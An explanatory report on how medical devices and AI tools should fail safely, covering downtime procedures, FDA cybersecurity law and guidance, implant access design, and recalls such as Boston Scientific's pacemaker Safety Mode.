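After the outage, staff have to copy the paper notes into the electronic record, a step known as reconciliation. This step matters more when an AI tool uses the record. Suppose a system that predicts sepsis restarts after eight hours of downtime. Until someone enters the missing temperatures and blood pressures, it may rate a patient's risk from measurements taken before the patient got worse. An antibiotic dose missing from the record could also mislead the clinician, and a second nurse might give it again.

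Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often underprepare for downtime and that downtime procedures are associated with medical errors. After the CrowdStrike failure, the American Hospital Association advised hospitals to test their emergency plans and to identify the likely impact and the downtime procedures for all life-critical and mission-critical technology, including technology from outside suppliers. The advice was not specific to AI, but it would cover a critical cloud model run by another company. A drill that disconnects only the records system could easily leave the loss of such a model untested.

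Some guidance deals with AI directly. Pedersen and colleagues cite a curriculum from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy on using AI safely. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals build AI literacy into training, including the duties under the EU's AI Act. They also recommend scheduling practice with AI switched off and auditing performance with and without AI separately.

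Separate audits are a good idea, but they need many procedures. If a doctor does 100 unaided colonoscopies in each of two periods, chance alone will typically move the detection rate by about six points, as much as the decline in the Polish study. Detecting a decline of that size reliably would take about 800 colonoscopies in each period. A hospital could reach that number by pooling its doctors' results, but it would then learn little about any one of them.

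### Patients at home

At home, the person who has to take over is often the person the fault has made ill. Someone whose glucose has fallen too low may be confused, and a person with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator has stopped may be unable to reach the programmer. Either may be asleep when the fault occurs. A louder alarm could wake a partner or parent, but it won't help a patient who lives alone and can't respond. For these patients, the safest fallback starts automatically and keeps working until someone can help, as insulin systems do when they return to a preset rate.

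Skills also vary more among people at home than among hospital staff. Most people in the main Omnipod 5 trial had already used a pump, but someone who starts on automated insulin soon after diagnosis may never have gone a whole day without the automation. During a fault, a person who never learned to manage without it is in much the same position as one who has lost the skill.

Help may also be unavailable when the device fails. Some of the Reddit posts that Straw and colleagues collected describe cyberattacks that disrupted home healthcare services and prevented treatment in the community. If a patient plans to phone the hospital when the device fails, an attack on the hospital can remove that fallback. A printed sheet with the current settings, manual doses and a second telephone number costs almost nothing and would still work during an attack.

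### What regular manual practice costs

Practice without AI probably helps people keep their skills, but patients may get worse care during that practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised colonoscopy trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the trials are right, doctors who switch the tool off for 100 colonoscopies will find no adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI.

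Suppose outages affect another 20 colonoscopies a year and practice completely prevents a loss of skill that would lower adenoma detection by six percentage points. The clinic would then find adenomas in about one extra patient a year during outages (20 × 0.06 = 1.2). On these numbers, practising on patients does more harm than good.

This estimate depends on how much the tool helps and whether practice has wider benefits. In the Polish study, after the tool was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. With that difference, doctors would miss adenomas in about three additional patients during the practice sessions, instead of eight. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial gained nothing from AI, so practicing without it might not reduce their detection rate. If practice also made doctors better at catching what the tool misses, a gain of one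 percentage point across the 880 remaining colonoscopies would help about nine patients, enough to offset even the higher estimate of eight. None of these colonoscopy studies measured that benefit.

Inexperienced doctors are the hardest case because they have the most to learn from working unaided, but in Norway their detection rate was 7.6 points higher with AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who also wrote about the Polish study, recommend regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence for trainees. An experienced colleague could watch these sessions and point out missed polyps, which would reduce the risk to patients. Simulation would avoid that risk entirely. Van de Sande and colleagues accept either simulation or routine work as practice.

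The trade-off between practice and safety varies with the device and the patient. An adult who practises manual insulin dosing for an afternoon, with a working sensor and a clinician to call, will probably spend only a few minutes less per hour in the target range. Overnight practice would not be worth the risk for a child, whose glucose control benefits most from automation at night. For a drug that supports blood pressure during surgery, even a short lapse can injure the patient, so staff should practise on a simulator.

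## What should a device do when it may have been tampered with?

If someone may have tampered with a device, it should keep delivering any treatment the patient depends on, using parts the intruder couldn't have changed, and drop the connections it doesn't need. This is harder than responding to a breakdown, because the device's status messages may be false and its fallback mode may be compromised too.

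### How tampering differs from a breakdown

A broken sensor sends whatever reading the fault causes, so a simple check has a fair chance of catching it, but an intruder may choose a reading that looks normal. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that work well for detecting messages corrupted by electrical noise, offer no protection against deliberate changes. FDA recommends cryptographic authentication, which shows that a message came from a trusted source and was not altered on the way. An authenticated message can still be wrong, for example when someone sleeps on a genuine glucose sensor and it sends false lows, so a pump also needs the ordinary checks on its readings.

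Manufacturers can often estimate how frequently a part will break. According to FDA, they can't estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, so they should assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. Judged this way, a minor software error can become a serious one. A monitor screen that freezes by accident for a minute about once a year may be acceptable, but not if an intruder can make it freeze all day.

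Tampering can also affect many devices at once. Suppose a ward has 20 bedside monitors, and each breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Two or more will break down on the same day only about once in 15 years, so one spare monitor is a reasonable backup. But if all 20 have the same weakness, an intruder could make them restart together. FDA uses the example of monitors restarting at the same time to show that there may be too few staff to watch every patient.

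A fallback offers no protection if it depends on the compromised part. For example, an insulin pump may return to a preset rate when its algorithm fails. If one compromised app can change both the algorithm's settings and the preset rate, the pump will fall back to whatever rate the intruder stored. A supervisory layer meant to limit the algorithm has the same weakness if an intruder can reach it through that algorithm. A second glucose sensor doesn't help if both sensors report through the same compromised phone, but a fingerstick meter with its own screen provides an independent check.

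### Keeping treatment going during an attack

Shutting down at the first sign of tampering is a poor default for a device that sustains life, because an intruder could stop treatment just by triggering the tamper detection. FDA recommends weighing benefits and risks before letting a security event change how the device normally works. After several failed login attempts, a pacemaker can reasonably refuse a connection and record the event, but it should keep pacing.

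The guidance makes several recommendations on resilience:

- Critical functions and data should stay protected even if an intruder has compromised part of the device, for example by running them separately from the rest of the software.
- An authorised user should be able to restore a trusted default configuration.
- Manufacturers should specify how well each component works when it loses contact with the rest of the system, including for a long time.
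- The device should withstand network outages and excessive traffic.

How much a patient loses by disconnecting a device depends on where the essential calculation happens. Omnipod 5 calculates doses on the pump and can keep working without the phone, but a patient using UpDoc would not receive the next dose recommendation if it were disconnected from the cloud. Neither system's published dosing algorithm is a learned model, but disconnecting would have the same effect if it were.

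A trusted configuration can be out of date even if no one has tampered with it, as can happen with a brain stimulator's fixed settings. Someone has to keep an up-to-date record of the settings elsewhere and compare the restored settings with it.

Returning to an older version of the software after a bad update causes a similar problem, because the older version may contain the weakness that the update fixed. FDA advises against allowing such downgrades unless absolutely necessary for safety, and says the device should log them. A manufacturer therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on restoring old software.

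The guidance also recommends storing security logs away from the device. This is sensible because someone who could change a dose might also be able to erase the record of the change.

Checking the authenticity of a learned model's software before it runs could reveal that someone had replaced the approved model, but not that someone had corrupted the training data before approval, because the device would still be running the version the manufacturer intended. Restoring a backup would restore the fault too. A simple controller that never used the training data would be a safer fallback.

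### What section 524B requires

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has made cybersecurity a legal requirement for many new devices since March 29, 2023. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, as the section is titled in the U.S. Code, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

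FDA interprets "can connect" broadly, whether or not the manufacturer meant the device to go online. Bluetooth counts, as do a USB port that only service technicians use and the magnetic link between an implant and its programmer.

A company that applies to sell a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including how it will disclose them
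- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a reasonable regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

FDA may add requirements by regulation and exempt types of device. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) explains that FDA was to add these duties to its "refuse to accept" checklist that October. FDA can turn away an application that fails this checklist without giving it a full review.

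The duties apply only when a manufacturer files an application, so they don't cover a pump that has been on sale since 2015 until its manufacturer has to apply for approval of a change. They then apply even if the change is unrelated to security, such as a new sterilisation method. FDA asks for less paperwork in that case, but the company must still provide the list of components and should report any critical vulnerabilities. FDA also keeps its general powers over the safety of older devices.

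*From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that companies may also face enforcement under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the US government.

### What FDA's 2026 guidance adds

The law doesn't mention fallback modes, so the advice on resilience comes from FDA's guidance, which isn't binding. The current version is dated February 3, 2026, and the previous one appeared in June 2025. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* explains that FDA revised it partly to match new quality-system rules, so the security advice is older than the date suggests.

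The guidance starts with threat modelling, in which designers map the whole system, identify what could go wrong at each point, and choose defences. FDA recommends assuming that an adversary already controls the hospital network. Designers of a closed-loop drug pump should therefore consider what the patient would receive if sensor messages were false, late or missing. The model should also cover suppliers, maintenance and disposal, which an ordinary safety analysis might overlook.

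FDA wants the results to cover the system as a whole, possible harm to many patients at once, the route by which updates reach the device, and individual uses such as programming an implant or delivering treatment. The multi-patient analysis is particularly relevant to fallback design because a plan that sends a nurse to each failed pump may work for one pump but not for 50.

When someone discovers a flaw in a component that many products share, the manufacturer can search its software lists instead of investigating every product. FDA also recommends recording how well the supplier maintains each component and when support will end. If support ends in 2030 and patients will have the implant until 2036, the manufacturer needs a plan for the other six years. It could arrange access to the source code in advance or design the device so that another component can replace the old one.

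Patches help only once they reach the device. FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers track the share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch takes to develop, and how long it takes to reach all the devices in use. Suppose a company writes a patch in 20 days but needs 200 more to install it everywhere. The last patients to get it are exposed for 220 days, and writing the patch faster could save them at most 20. Manufacturers should also plan for an update that loses its connection halfway through, which could otherwise leave a patient with a device that can run neither the old software nor the new.

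Users have to do some of the work. The guidance suggests that labelling describe any backup mode, how the device responds to a security event, and how to restore its configuration. If a manufacturer expects patients to manage a risk, it should consider testing whether they can. Someone with a monitor at home may be unable to change a firewall setting, for example, even though this may be routine for a hospital's IT department.

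### AI guidance from the health sector

FDA says the guidance's security objectives apply to devices containing AI, but gives no separate recommendations for those devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does name corrupted training data among the threats manufacturers should consider.

In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government, previewed AI security guidance that it planned to publish in 2026. The guidance was to cover training, cyber operations, governance, secure design of medical devices, and the risks of using outside AI suppliers. The cyber operations part was to include playbooks for detecting, responding to and recovering from AI security incidents.

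Supplier risk probably needs the most attention. Section 524B requires a list of software components but doesn't mention models or training data. A manufacturer could list every component in its app and still know very little about the foundation model that answers patients' questions.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

Once a device is in use, the manufacturer has to decide how urgently to fix a vulnerability. Under FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already on the market, the urgency depends on how easily someone could exploit it and how badly a patient could be hurt. The risk is controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if it isn't. The manufacturer must classify the risk as one or the other, even in a borderline case.

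The right response depends on the device as well as the flaw. A weakness that lets someone change a thermometer's reading may be a controlled risk, while one that lets someone change an insulin dose could be fatal. In one of FDA's examples, malware has infected a blood gas analyser but can't change its data or affect its performance. The risk is controlled, so removing the malware and strengthening the device's defences counts as routine maintenance. In another example, a flaw lets outsiders view patients' records but not edit them. That risk is also controlled, because a loss of privacy doesn't count as patient harm under FDA's guidance.

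Manufacturers should fix uncontrolled risks as quickly as possible. If a patch isn't ready, they can recommend a compensating control, a protection that users add themselves. For example, if a device works safely without the hospital network, staff can block access to it from that network. A warning doesn't count as a complete fix unless it offers an adequate way to reduce the danger.

This system's weak point is that manufacturers judge their own products. They generally don't have to report routine security patches to FDA as corrections, which gives them a reason to classify a borderline risk as controlled. Their judgement can also go out of date. FDA warns that a weakness will probably become easier to exploit over a device's life, and some implants stay in the body for more than a decade.

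### The emergency-access conflict

Strict access control protects an implant from intruders but may keep out a doctor who needs to change its settings in an emergency. Suppose a woman with a pacemaker collapses while travelling. The nearest hospital has never treated her, she can't give anyone a password, and her own clinic is closed. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues described this conflict in *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (2008).

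An invented example shows why it is hard to use numbers to decide whether to lock implants. Suppose 200 patients a year need an emergency change at a hospital without the right credentials, and the delay kills 1% of them. Locking the implants would then cause two deaths a year, so it would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than two deaths a year from intrusions. Hospitals could count the emergencies, but nobody can estimate the intrusions as reliably. The absence of past attacks isn't very reassuring if a single attack could reach thousands of patients.

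Some proposals give access to whoever is physically close to the patient. FDA suggests requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before a device carries out a potentially harmful command. It also describes a programmer that gains extra privileges through near-field communication, which works only at very short range. This suits an emergency because it gives access to a doctor at the bedside and helps block remote intruders. It offers less protection against someone who can get close to the patient.

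Other researchers proposed protection that the patient can take off. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Fu and Kohno, 2008) described a "cloaker", a wearable device that blocks unauthorised access to the implant. In an emergency, staff remove it to gain access. In *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (2011), Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues built a similar "shield" that works with existing implants, so patients wouldn't need surgery to benefit. Both designs put treatment ahead of security when the wearable is missing. However, patients have to wear the device and keep it charged, and they lose their protection whenever they forget.

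Schechter (2010), in *Security That Is Meant to Be Skin Deep*, proposed storing the access key in a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. The patient would always have the key, even when unconscious, but the emergency team would need an ultraviolet lamp and would have to know where to look. The key would also be hard to change if someone copied it.

Patients may reject a design that engineers like. For *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems. The patients disliked some systems that would have worked technically, and their concerns included self-image and unwelcome cultural or historical associations. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but enough to show that manufacturers should ask patients before choosing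 a security system such as a tattoo.

Limiting what emergency access allows reduces the conflict. FDA recommends giving each user only the privileges they need. Many pacemakers already offer limited emergency access without a password, since holding a magnet over the implant usually switches it to a fixed pacing rate. A doctor can't reprogram the device this way, but the fixed rate may support the patient until someone with full access arrives.

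### Four security cases

These four cases show what people gave up to make a device safer, although none of the flaws was in a machine-learning component.

| Case | Main advice | What users gave up | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott pacemakers, 2017 | Discuss a software update at the next clinic visit | Normal settings for about three minutes | FDA knew of none |
| Medtronic insulin pumps, 2019 | Ask about changing to a newer pump | The old pump and, for some, home-built automation | FDA knew of no confirmed cases |
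| Contec patient monitors, 2025 | Disconnect from networks, or stop using the monitor if the patient needs remote monitoring | Remote monitoring or the whole monitor | FDA knew of none |
| IntelePACS imaging software, 2026 | Restrict access until a patch is ready | Some ease of access | Yesil mentions none |

About 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States were affected by a security flaw, and FDA's August 2017 notice advised against removing them. A clinician could install the security update from outside the body, but this depended on a working fallback. While the update loaded, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute, with its life-sustaining functions still available, and then returned to its earlier settings.

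The update carried its own risk. In Abbott's experience, 0.003% of earlier updates had caused a complete loss of function, which would mean about 14 patients if all 465,000 had the update. The risk to each patient was very small, but FDA knew of no one harmed by the security flaw. It was reasonable to leave the decision to patients and their doctors, and to suggest that patients who couldn't manage without pacing have the update where emergency pacing was available.

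Someone nearby could change the settings on Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and some MiniMed Paradigm pumps and cause them to deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic could not adequately fix this with an update, so it recalled the pumps in June 2019 and offered replacements. It identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using the affected pumps. FDA told patients that, until they switched, they should keep the pump under their control, watch their glucose closely and cancel any bolus they hadn't requested, but this advice is much less useful to someone who is asleep.

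Some users had a reason to keep the old pumps. Home-built closed-loop systems such as OpenAPS needed a pump that accepted commands from outside software, and many newer pumps did not. For these users, switching to a more secure pump could mean going back to adjusting insulin manually, and losing automatic adjustment would probably matter most overnight.

Contec's CMS8000 monitor, also sold as the Epsimed MN-120, displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. In January 2025, FDA warned that an unauthorised person could control it remotely and that it sent patient data elsewhere when connected to the internet. No patch was available at the time. Patients who needed only the display could keep using the monitor if they unplugged the network cable and turned off wireless connections. FDA told patients who relied on remote monitoring, or who couldn't turn off the wireless connection,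 to stop using the monitor and ask their healthcare provider for an alternative.

Disconnection was a good fallback in a hospital room where a nurse could see the screen. The screen offers little protection to someone alone at home because nobody else can see it, which is why FDA treated the two uses differently.

IntelePACS, made by Intelerad, stores and displays medical images. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a flaw in the software could let an intruder take over an administrator's session, change or delete studies, and lock out staff. Hospitals could keep using the software, but Intelerad told them to tighten access controls while it developed patches. Yesil calls the flaw an immediate threat, but FDA put the recall in Class II, the middle of its three categories.

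A radiologist may notice the gap left by a deleted scan, but an altered scan could mislead both the radiologist and any AI tool that reads images from the same archive. Their agreement would therefore be poor evidence that the image was genuine. A backup archive helps only if it keeps older copies, because one that copies every change immediately will copy the altered scan too.

Similar flaws led to at least two other imaging recalls in 2026. FDA's record for GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer describes exposed login details that could let someone manipulate data or make the system unavailable. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reports a Class II recall over a weakness in how a connected server checks users' identities. FDA attributed both recalls to software design. A hospital that disconnects a scanner in such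 cases also needs another way to get its images to the doctors who read them.

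## What do recalls show about failures and fallback modes?

Recalls show that a fallback mode can injure the patients it should protect. The clearest case is Safety Mode, the backup state in Boston Scientific's Accolade family of pacemakers. The failure did not involve AI. A battery defect triggered a fixed rule in conventional software that permanently switched the pacemaker to Safety Mode, which some patients could not tolerate.

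### How a battery fault triggered Safety Mode

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to the heart when its own rhythm is too slow. The Accolade family also includes cardiac resynchronisation pacemakers, which help people with heart failure by coordinating the two lower chambers of the heart (the ventricles). Boston Scientific (2024) traced the fault to the battery factory, where differences in assembly technique left too much lithium salt in some batteries. Late in its life, such a battery can develop a high internal impedance, so its voltage dips when the pacemaker needs extra power. Safety Mode then starts in four steps:

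1. The pacemaker begins a wireless data session, which uses more power than anything else it does.
2. The voltage falls below a minimum, so the system resets and the session ends.
3. Later sessions cause more resets.
4. After three resets within 48 hours, the pacemaker enters Safety Mode.

About 70% of these events happened while clinic staff were checking the pacemaker, which made routine safety checks the most common trigger but meant someone was there to help. Both deaths that Boston Scientific had reported by December 2024 followed a switch to Safety Mode outside a clinic. For vulnerable patients with an ageing battery, the company asked clinics to consider having the patient lie down during checks, with resuscitation equipment and trained staff at hand.

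Three resets in two days are good evidence that something is wrong, but they don't show the cause. This pacemaker could still pace normally as long as it didn't use its radio. Safety Mode suits a much worse failure, and it removed pacing functions that still worked. Switching off the radio would have been a better response to this fault, and the company's later software does roughly that.

### Why some patients could not tolerate it

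Safety Mode has the same settings for everyone, and nobody can reprogram them:

| Safety Mode setting | Problem it can cause |
|---|---|
| Paces only the ventricles, at 72.5 beats a minute | The upper and lower chambers may beat out of sequence |
| Can count a signal as small as 0.25 mV as a heartbeat | Other electrical activity may pass for a heartbeat |
| Senses between the tip of the lead (the wire in the heart) and the pacemaker's case | The circuit picks up activity in the chest muscles |
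| Sends pulses of 5 volts lasting 1 millisecond | The battery drains faster, and nearby muscles may twitch |
| Ignores magnets | Emergency staff can't use a magnet to force a fixed pacing rate |

The combination of the two sensing settings is the most dangerous. When a patient tenses the chest muscles, the pacemaker may register the muscles' electrical activity as a heartbeat and withhold the next pulse. Patients whose hearts keep a reasonable rhythm without help may hardly notice, but others may faint, and could die if the pause lasts long enough. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) warns that doctors can't reliably predict who is susceptible by asking patients to tense their muscles. It cites a study of 121 Veterans Affairs centres, in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemaker entered Safety Mode had a major complication, such as fainting, a fall with injury or death.

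Safety Mode may use strong pulses because a backup mode can't rely on stored information about how strong a pulse each patient needs, and a strong pulse should work for nearly everyone. But these pulses put a heavier load on a battery that is already having trouble supplying power. A pulse's energy is proportional to *V*²*t*, where *V* is its voltage and *t* its duration. A Safety Mode pulse of 5 volts for 1 millisecond therefore uses (5/2.5)² × (1/0.4) = 10 times the energy of a pulse at an illustrative everyday setting of 2.5 volts for 0.4 milliseconds. A pacemaker normally keeps three months of power in reserve so that doctors can schedule a replacement, but in Safety Mode the reserve may not last that long.

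A patient may not know that their pacemaker has entered Safety Mode. According to FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), Safety Mode can be detected only at an office visit or through remote monitoring. For a patient without remote monitoring, the pacemaker is "fail-quiet" in Vasserman and colleagues' sense, and fainting could be the first sign of the problem.

### A fallback with no way back

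FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* says Safety Mode is irreversible, so the patient needs surgery to replace the device. The surgery is risky in this mode because the electrical tool that surgeons use to cut tissue and stop bleeding can produce signals that make the pacemaker withhold pulses. Pacing also fails when the surgeon lifts the pacemaker out of the chest, because its case is one of the two electrical contacts. The Heart Rhythm Alliance, a patient charity, advises that people who depend on pacing may need a temporary pacing wire during the operation.

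A permanent fallback makes some sense, since repeated resets could mean that the main computer is no longer reliable. But a clinic that has found and removed the cause should ideally be able to restore normal pacing.

Returning a device to normal operation is only a temporary remedy if whatever triggered the fallback is still there. *High-impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes a different pacemaker fallback, a "safety switch" that changes how the pacemaker senses the heart after an abnormal reading from a lead. As in Safety Mode, electrical noise could then stop pacing. Clinicians at first reversed the switch by reprogramming the pacemaker, but five patients then had repeated switches on the same lead, and two patients with significant pauses needed early surgery.

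### An earlier warning from Ingenio

Accolade was the second pacemaker family with this problem. In June 2021, Boston Scientific warned that long-life batteries in its older Ingenio family could cause the same resets. That recall covered 48,000 devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall of 48,000 Boston Scientific pacemakers, CRT-Ps*.

According to Boston Scientific's *Product Performance Report* (2026), the company expected at least a third of the affected Ingenio devices to enter Safety Mode before their batteries ran down. It initially put the lifetime risk of life-threatening harm from lost pacing at less than 1 in 15,000. By November 2023, it had raised the estimate to 1 in 769 at 11 years, about 20 times as high, and had reports of three deaths. It had also learned that older devices could stop pacing for up to about 20 seconds while switching to Safety Mode.

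The first estimate was too low partly because the fault appears late in a battery's life, and most of the devices had not yet reached that age. This is a general problem for implants, whose fallbacks can look safe for years because few patients have needed them.

### Software that solved one problem and caused others

The first Accolade recall, in December 2024, covered about 203,000 devices worldwide, according to MedTech Dive (2025). All were made before September 2018. Boston Scientific recommended early replacement for at-risk patients once their battery had four years or less remaining, but not for everyone. The FDA classified the recall as Class I in February 2025.

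In August 2025, the company released software that tests the battery every day with a very short burst of radio use. If the battery's impedance is high, the pacemaker alerts the clinic. If the impedance keeps rising, the pacemaker turns off its long-range wireless link before the resets can begin. The patient loses remote monitoring but keeps normal pacing, which is graceful degradation. Clinicians can still communicate with the pacemaker by holding a wand close to it.

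By September, the company had found two faults in the new software:

- It turned off wireless sessions but not the brief automatic wake-ups that start remote monitoring. These wake-ups could still trigger Safety Mode, though much less often.
- A magnet could disrupt the daily test and make a healthy battery look faulty. The pacemaker then turned off its wireless link unnecessarily, and the monitoring system could show a false replacement date, such as January 1, 2000.

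In *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*, a company spokesperson told Cardiovascular Business that neither fault affected sensing or treatment. The company continued to recommend the update, which was sound advice because Safety Mode was far more dangerous than a lost wireless link. But the second fault still mattered, because many clinics learn about pacemaker problems through that link.

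The company sent out a second update on March 19, 2026. FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* says the update fully resolves both faults and a third, which the company had found internally and which could leave the battery status stuck. Nobody had reported the third fault in a patient. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* puts the new recall at more than 1.4 million devices.

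The second update left several problems:

- The battery alert may be too sensitive, which could lead to unnecessary surgery. The company offers clinics advice on individual patients to reduce this risk.
- Communication by wand can still trigger Safety Mode in the clinic. The risk applies to pacemaker-dependent patients without remote monitoring who have certain models and three years or less of battery life.
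- When a battery problem turns off the wireless link, the patient appears on the clinic's "Patient Not Monitored" page only after 14 days. The earlier software raised an alert.

Some patients will also need surgery sooner. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) estimates a 7.6% chance, or about one in 13, that a resynchronisation pacemaker or long-life dual-chamber model will need early replacement. The devices that do are expected to lose an average of 10.9% of their projected life, or about 13 months for a ten-year battery. The average loss across all devices of these types is only about 1%, which understates the effect on patients who need early surgery.

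Boston Scientific was working on another update in March. FDA's timeline of the case, last revised on June 12, 2026, lists no later recall.

FDA attributes the recall to a nonconforming material or component. The American Hospital Association called the fault a "software-related battery issue", which could suggest that bad code caused it. Software was the remedy for the battery fault, although the first version had faults of its own.

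### What the injury figures include

By March 18, 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. Under US reporting rules, a serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent harm. Replacement surgery can therefore count as a serious injury even if the patient recovers fully.

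The total of 2,557 injuries probably includes many such operations, so it is not a count of people who collapsed. Boston Scientific describes early replacement as the most common clinical outcome. In its September 2025 notice, the company counted only 1,360 Safety Mode events worldwide, far fewer than the injuries it had reported six months later. More events will have occurred in those six months, but some of the injured patients may have had surgery before their pacemaker entered Safety Mode.

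The recall led doctors to replace more pacemakers and probably made them more likely to report problems, so the rise from 832 reported injuries in early 2025 doesn't mean that the danger tripled.

The deaths are more clearly related to the fallback, but the descriptions are brief. Three patients fainted after their pacemakers entered Safety Mode. They went to hospital and later died. A fourth patient died after a replacement procedure. Boston Scientific does not say whether Safety Mode caused each death.

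The risk of entering Safety Mode depends heavily on the type and age of the device. The September 2025 notice allows a comparison between the simple share of devices affected so far and the company's estimate for older devices:

| Pacemakers | Devices distributed | Safety Mode events | Share so far | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resynchronisation, first recall | 21,300 | 281 | 1.3% | 3.27% at 117 months |
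| Dual-chamber with standard battery, first recall | 123,400 | 605 | 0.5% | 0.75% at 102 months |
| Entire Accolade family | 1,839,400 | 1,360 | 0.07% | From 0.14% to 3.27%, depending on type |

The 0.07% in the bottom row understates the risk for older pacemakers because it includes many that are too new to have developed the fault. For a patient with a ten-year-old resynchronisation pacemaker from the first recall, 3.27% is a much better guide.

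### Whether other backup modes were safer

Other manufacturers' pacemakers have backup modes too. Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, searched FDA's database of adverse-event reports from 2021 to 2024. They found 574 major events:

| Backup mode | Major events |
|---|---|
| Boston Scientific's Safety Mode | 525 |
| Abbott's backup mode | 31 |
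| Medtronic's reset mode | 18 |
| Biotronik's backup mode | 0 |

These counts can't show that Safety Mode was 17 times as dangerous as Abbott's mode. Boston Scientific's battery fault sent more pacemakers into backup, and its recalls probably encouraged reporting. The database doesn't show how many of each company's devices entered backup without causing harm.

The descriptions of what went wrong are better evidence. A conference abstract with the same title, by Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), covered a longer period, from 2014 to 2024. Reports described withheld pulses or false sensing in 204 of 354 fainting events in Safety Mode, but in none of the 71 in Abbott's and Medtronic's modes. The comparison includes only patients who fainted, so it doesn't depend on how often each mode was triggered. Reports can omit the mechanism, but omissions are unlikely to explain such a large difference.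 Both analyses attribute the problem to Safety Mode's high sensitivity and conclude that the mode may be unsafe for people who depend on their pacemaker, and the evidence supports this. So many pacemakers entered Safety Mode because of the battery, but it was the mode's sensing settings that harmed so many of the people who then relied on it.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls of AI-enabled devices have so far produced broad statistics but no case as detailed as Accolade. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement from a device that was still running, followed by delayed or lost function.

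About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many faults were there from the start and that testing before sale missed them. But devices authorised less than a year before the study could only have had early recalls, which raises the figure.

Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data. Validation could well catch faults before sale, but the study can't prove that a lack of it caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault, and they may have larger departments for handling complaints.

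The number of recalls is also a poor measure of the number of faults. FDA's October 2025 listing for Accolade contained 27 Class I recalls for a single problem, because each model had its own entry. If FDA lists AI-enabled devices the same way, 182 recalls could represent far fewer faults. Some of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, since a scanner with one AI feature can be recalled for a loose cable.

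### Surgical navigation and heart pumps

The question of whether AI was at fault arises more directly with TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters reported that FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured. Most of the reports alleged that the system had shown instruments in the wrong place. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI.

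The increase in reports justifies an investigation, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose surgeons used the system in 10,000 operations before the change and 140,000 afterwards (both numbers are invented). Seven reports before and 100 after would then mean almost the same rate, about 0.7 per 1,000 operations. If the numbers of operations were equal, the rate would have risen about fourteenfold, but the cause could still be something else, such as a different change to the software or greater willingness to report.

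The 2026 alerts on Abiomed's Automated Impella Controllers, the bedside consoles for a small catheter-based heart pump, concern hardware and conventional software. They mention no AI, despite the product's name. *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (2026) lists several faults that Abiomed found by reviewing old service records. A console might fail to start or to recognise the cassette that supplies fluid to the pump. A sticking button might stop staff from selecting menu options and lead to loss of control of the console.

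The button is especially relevant to fallback design because a plan to hand control to a nurse fails if the fault also disables the controls the nurse needs. Abiomed recommended removing the affected controllers from use, but hospitals could keep using them while they waited for service, so that patients would not go without support. This is reasonable if there is no spare controller, because a pump with a small chance of failure is better than no pump.

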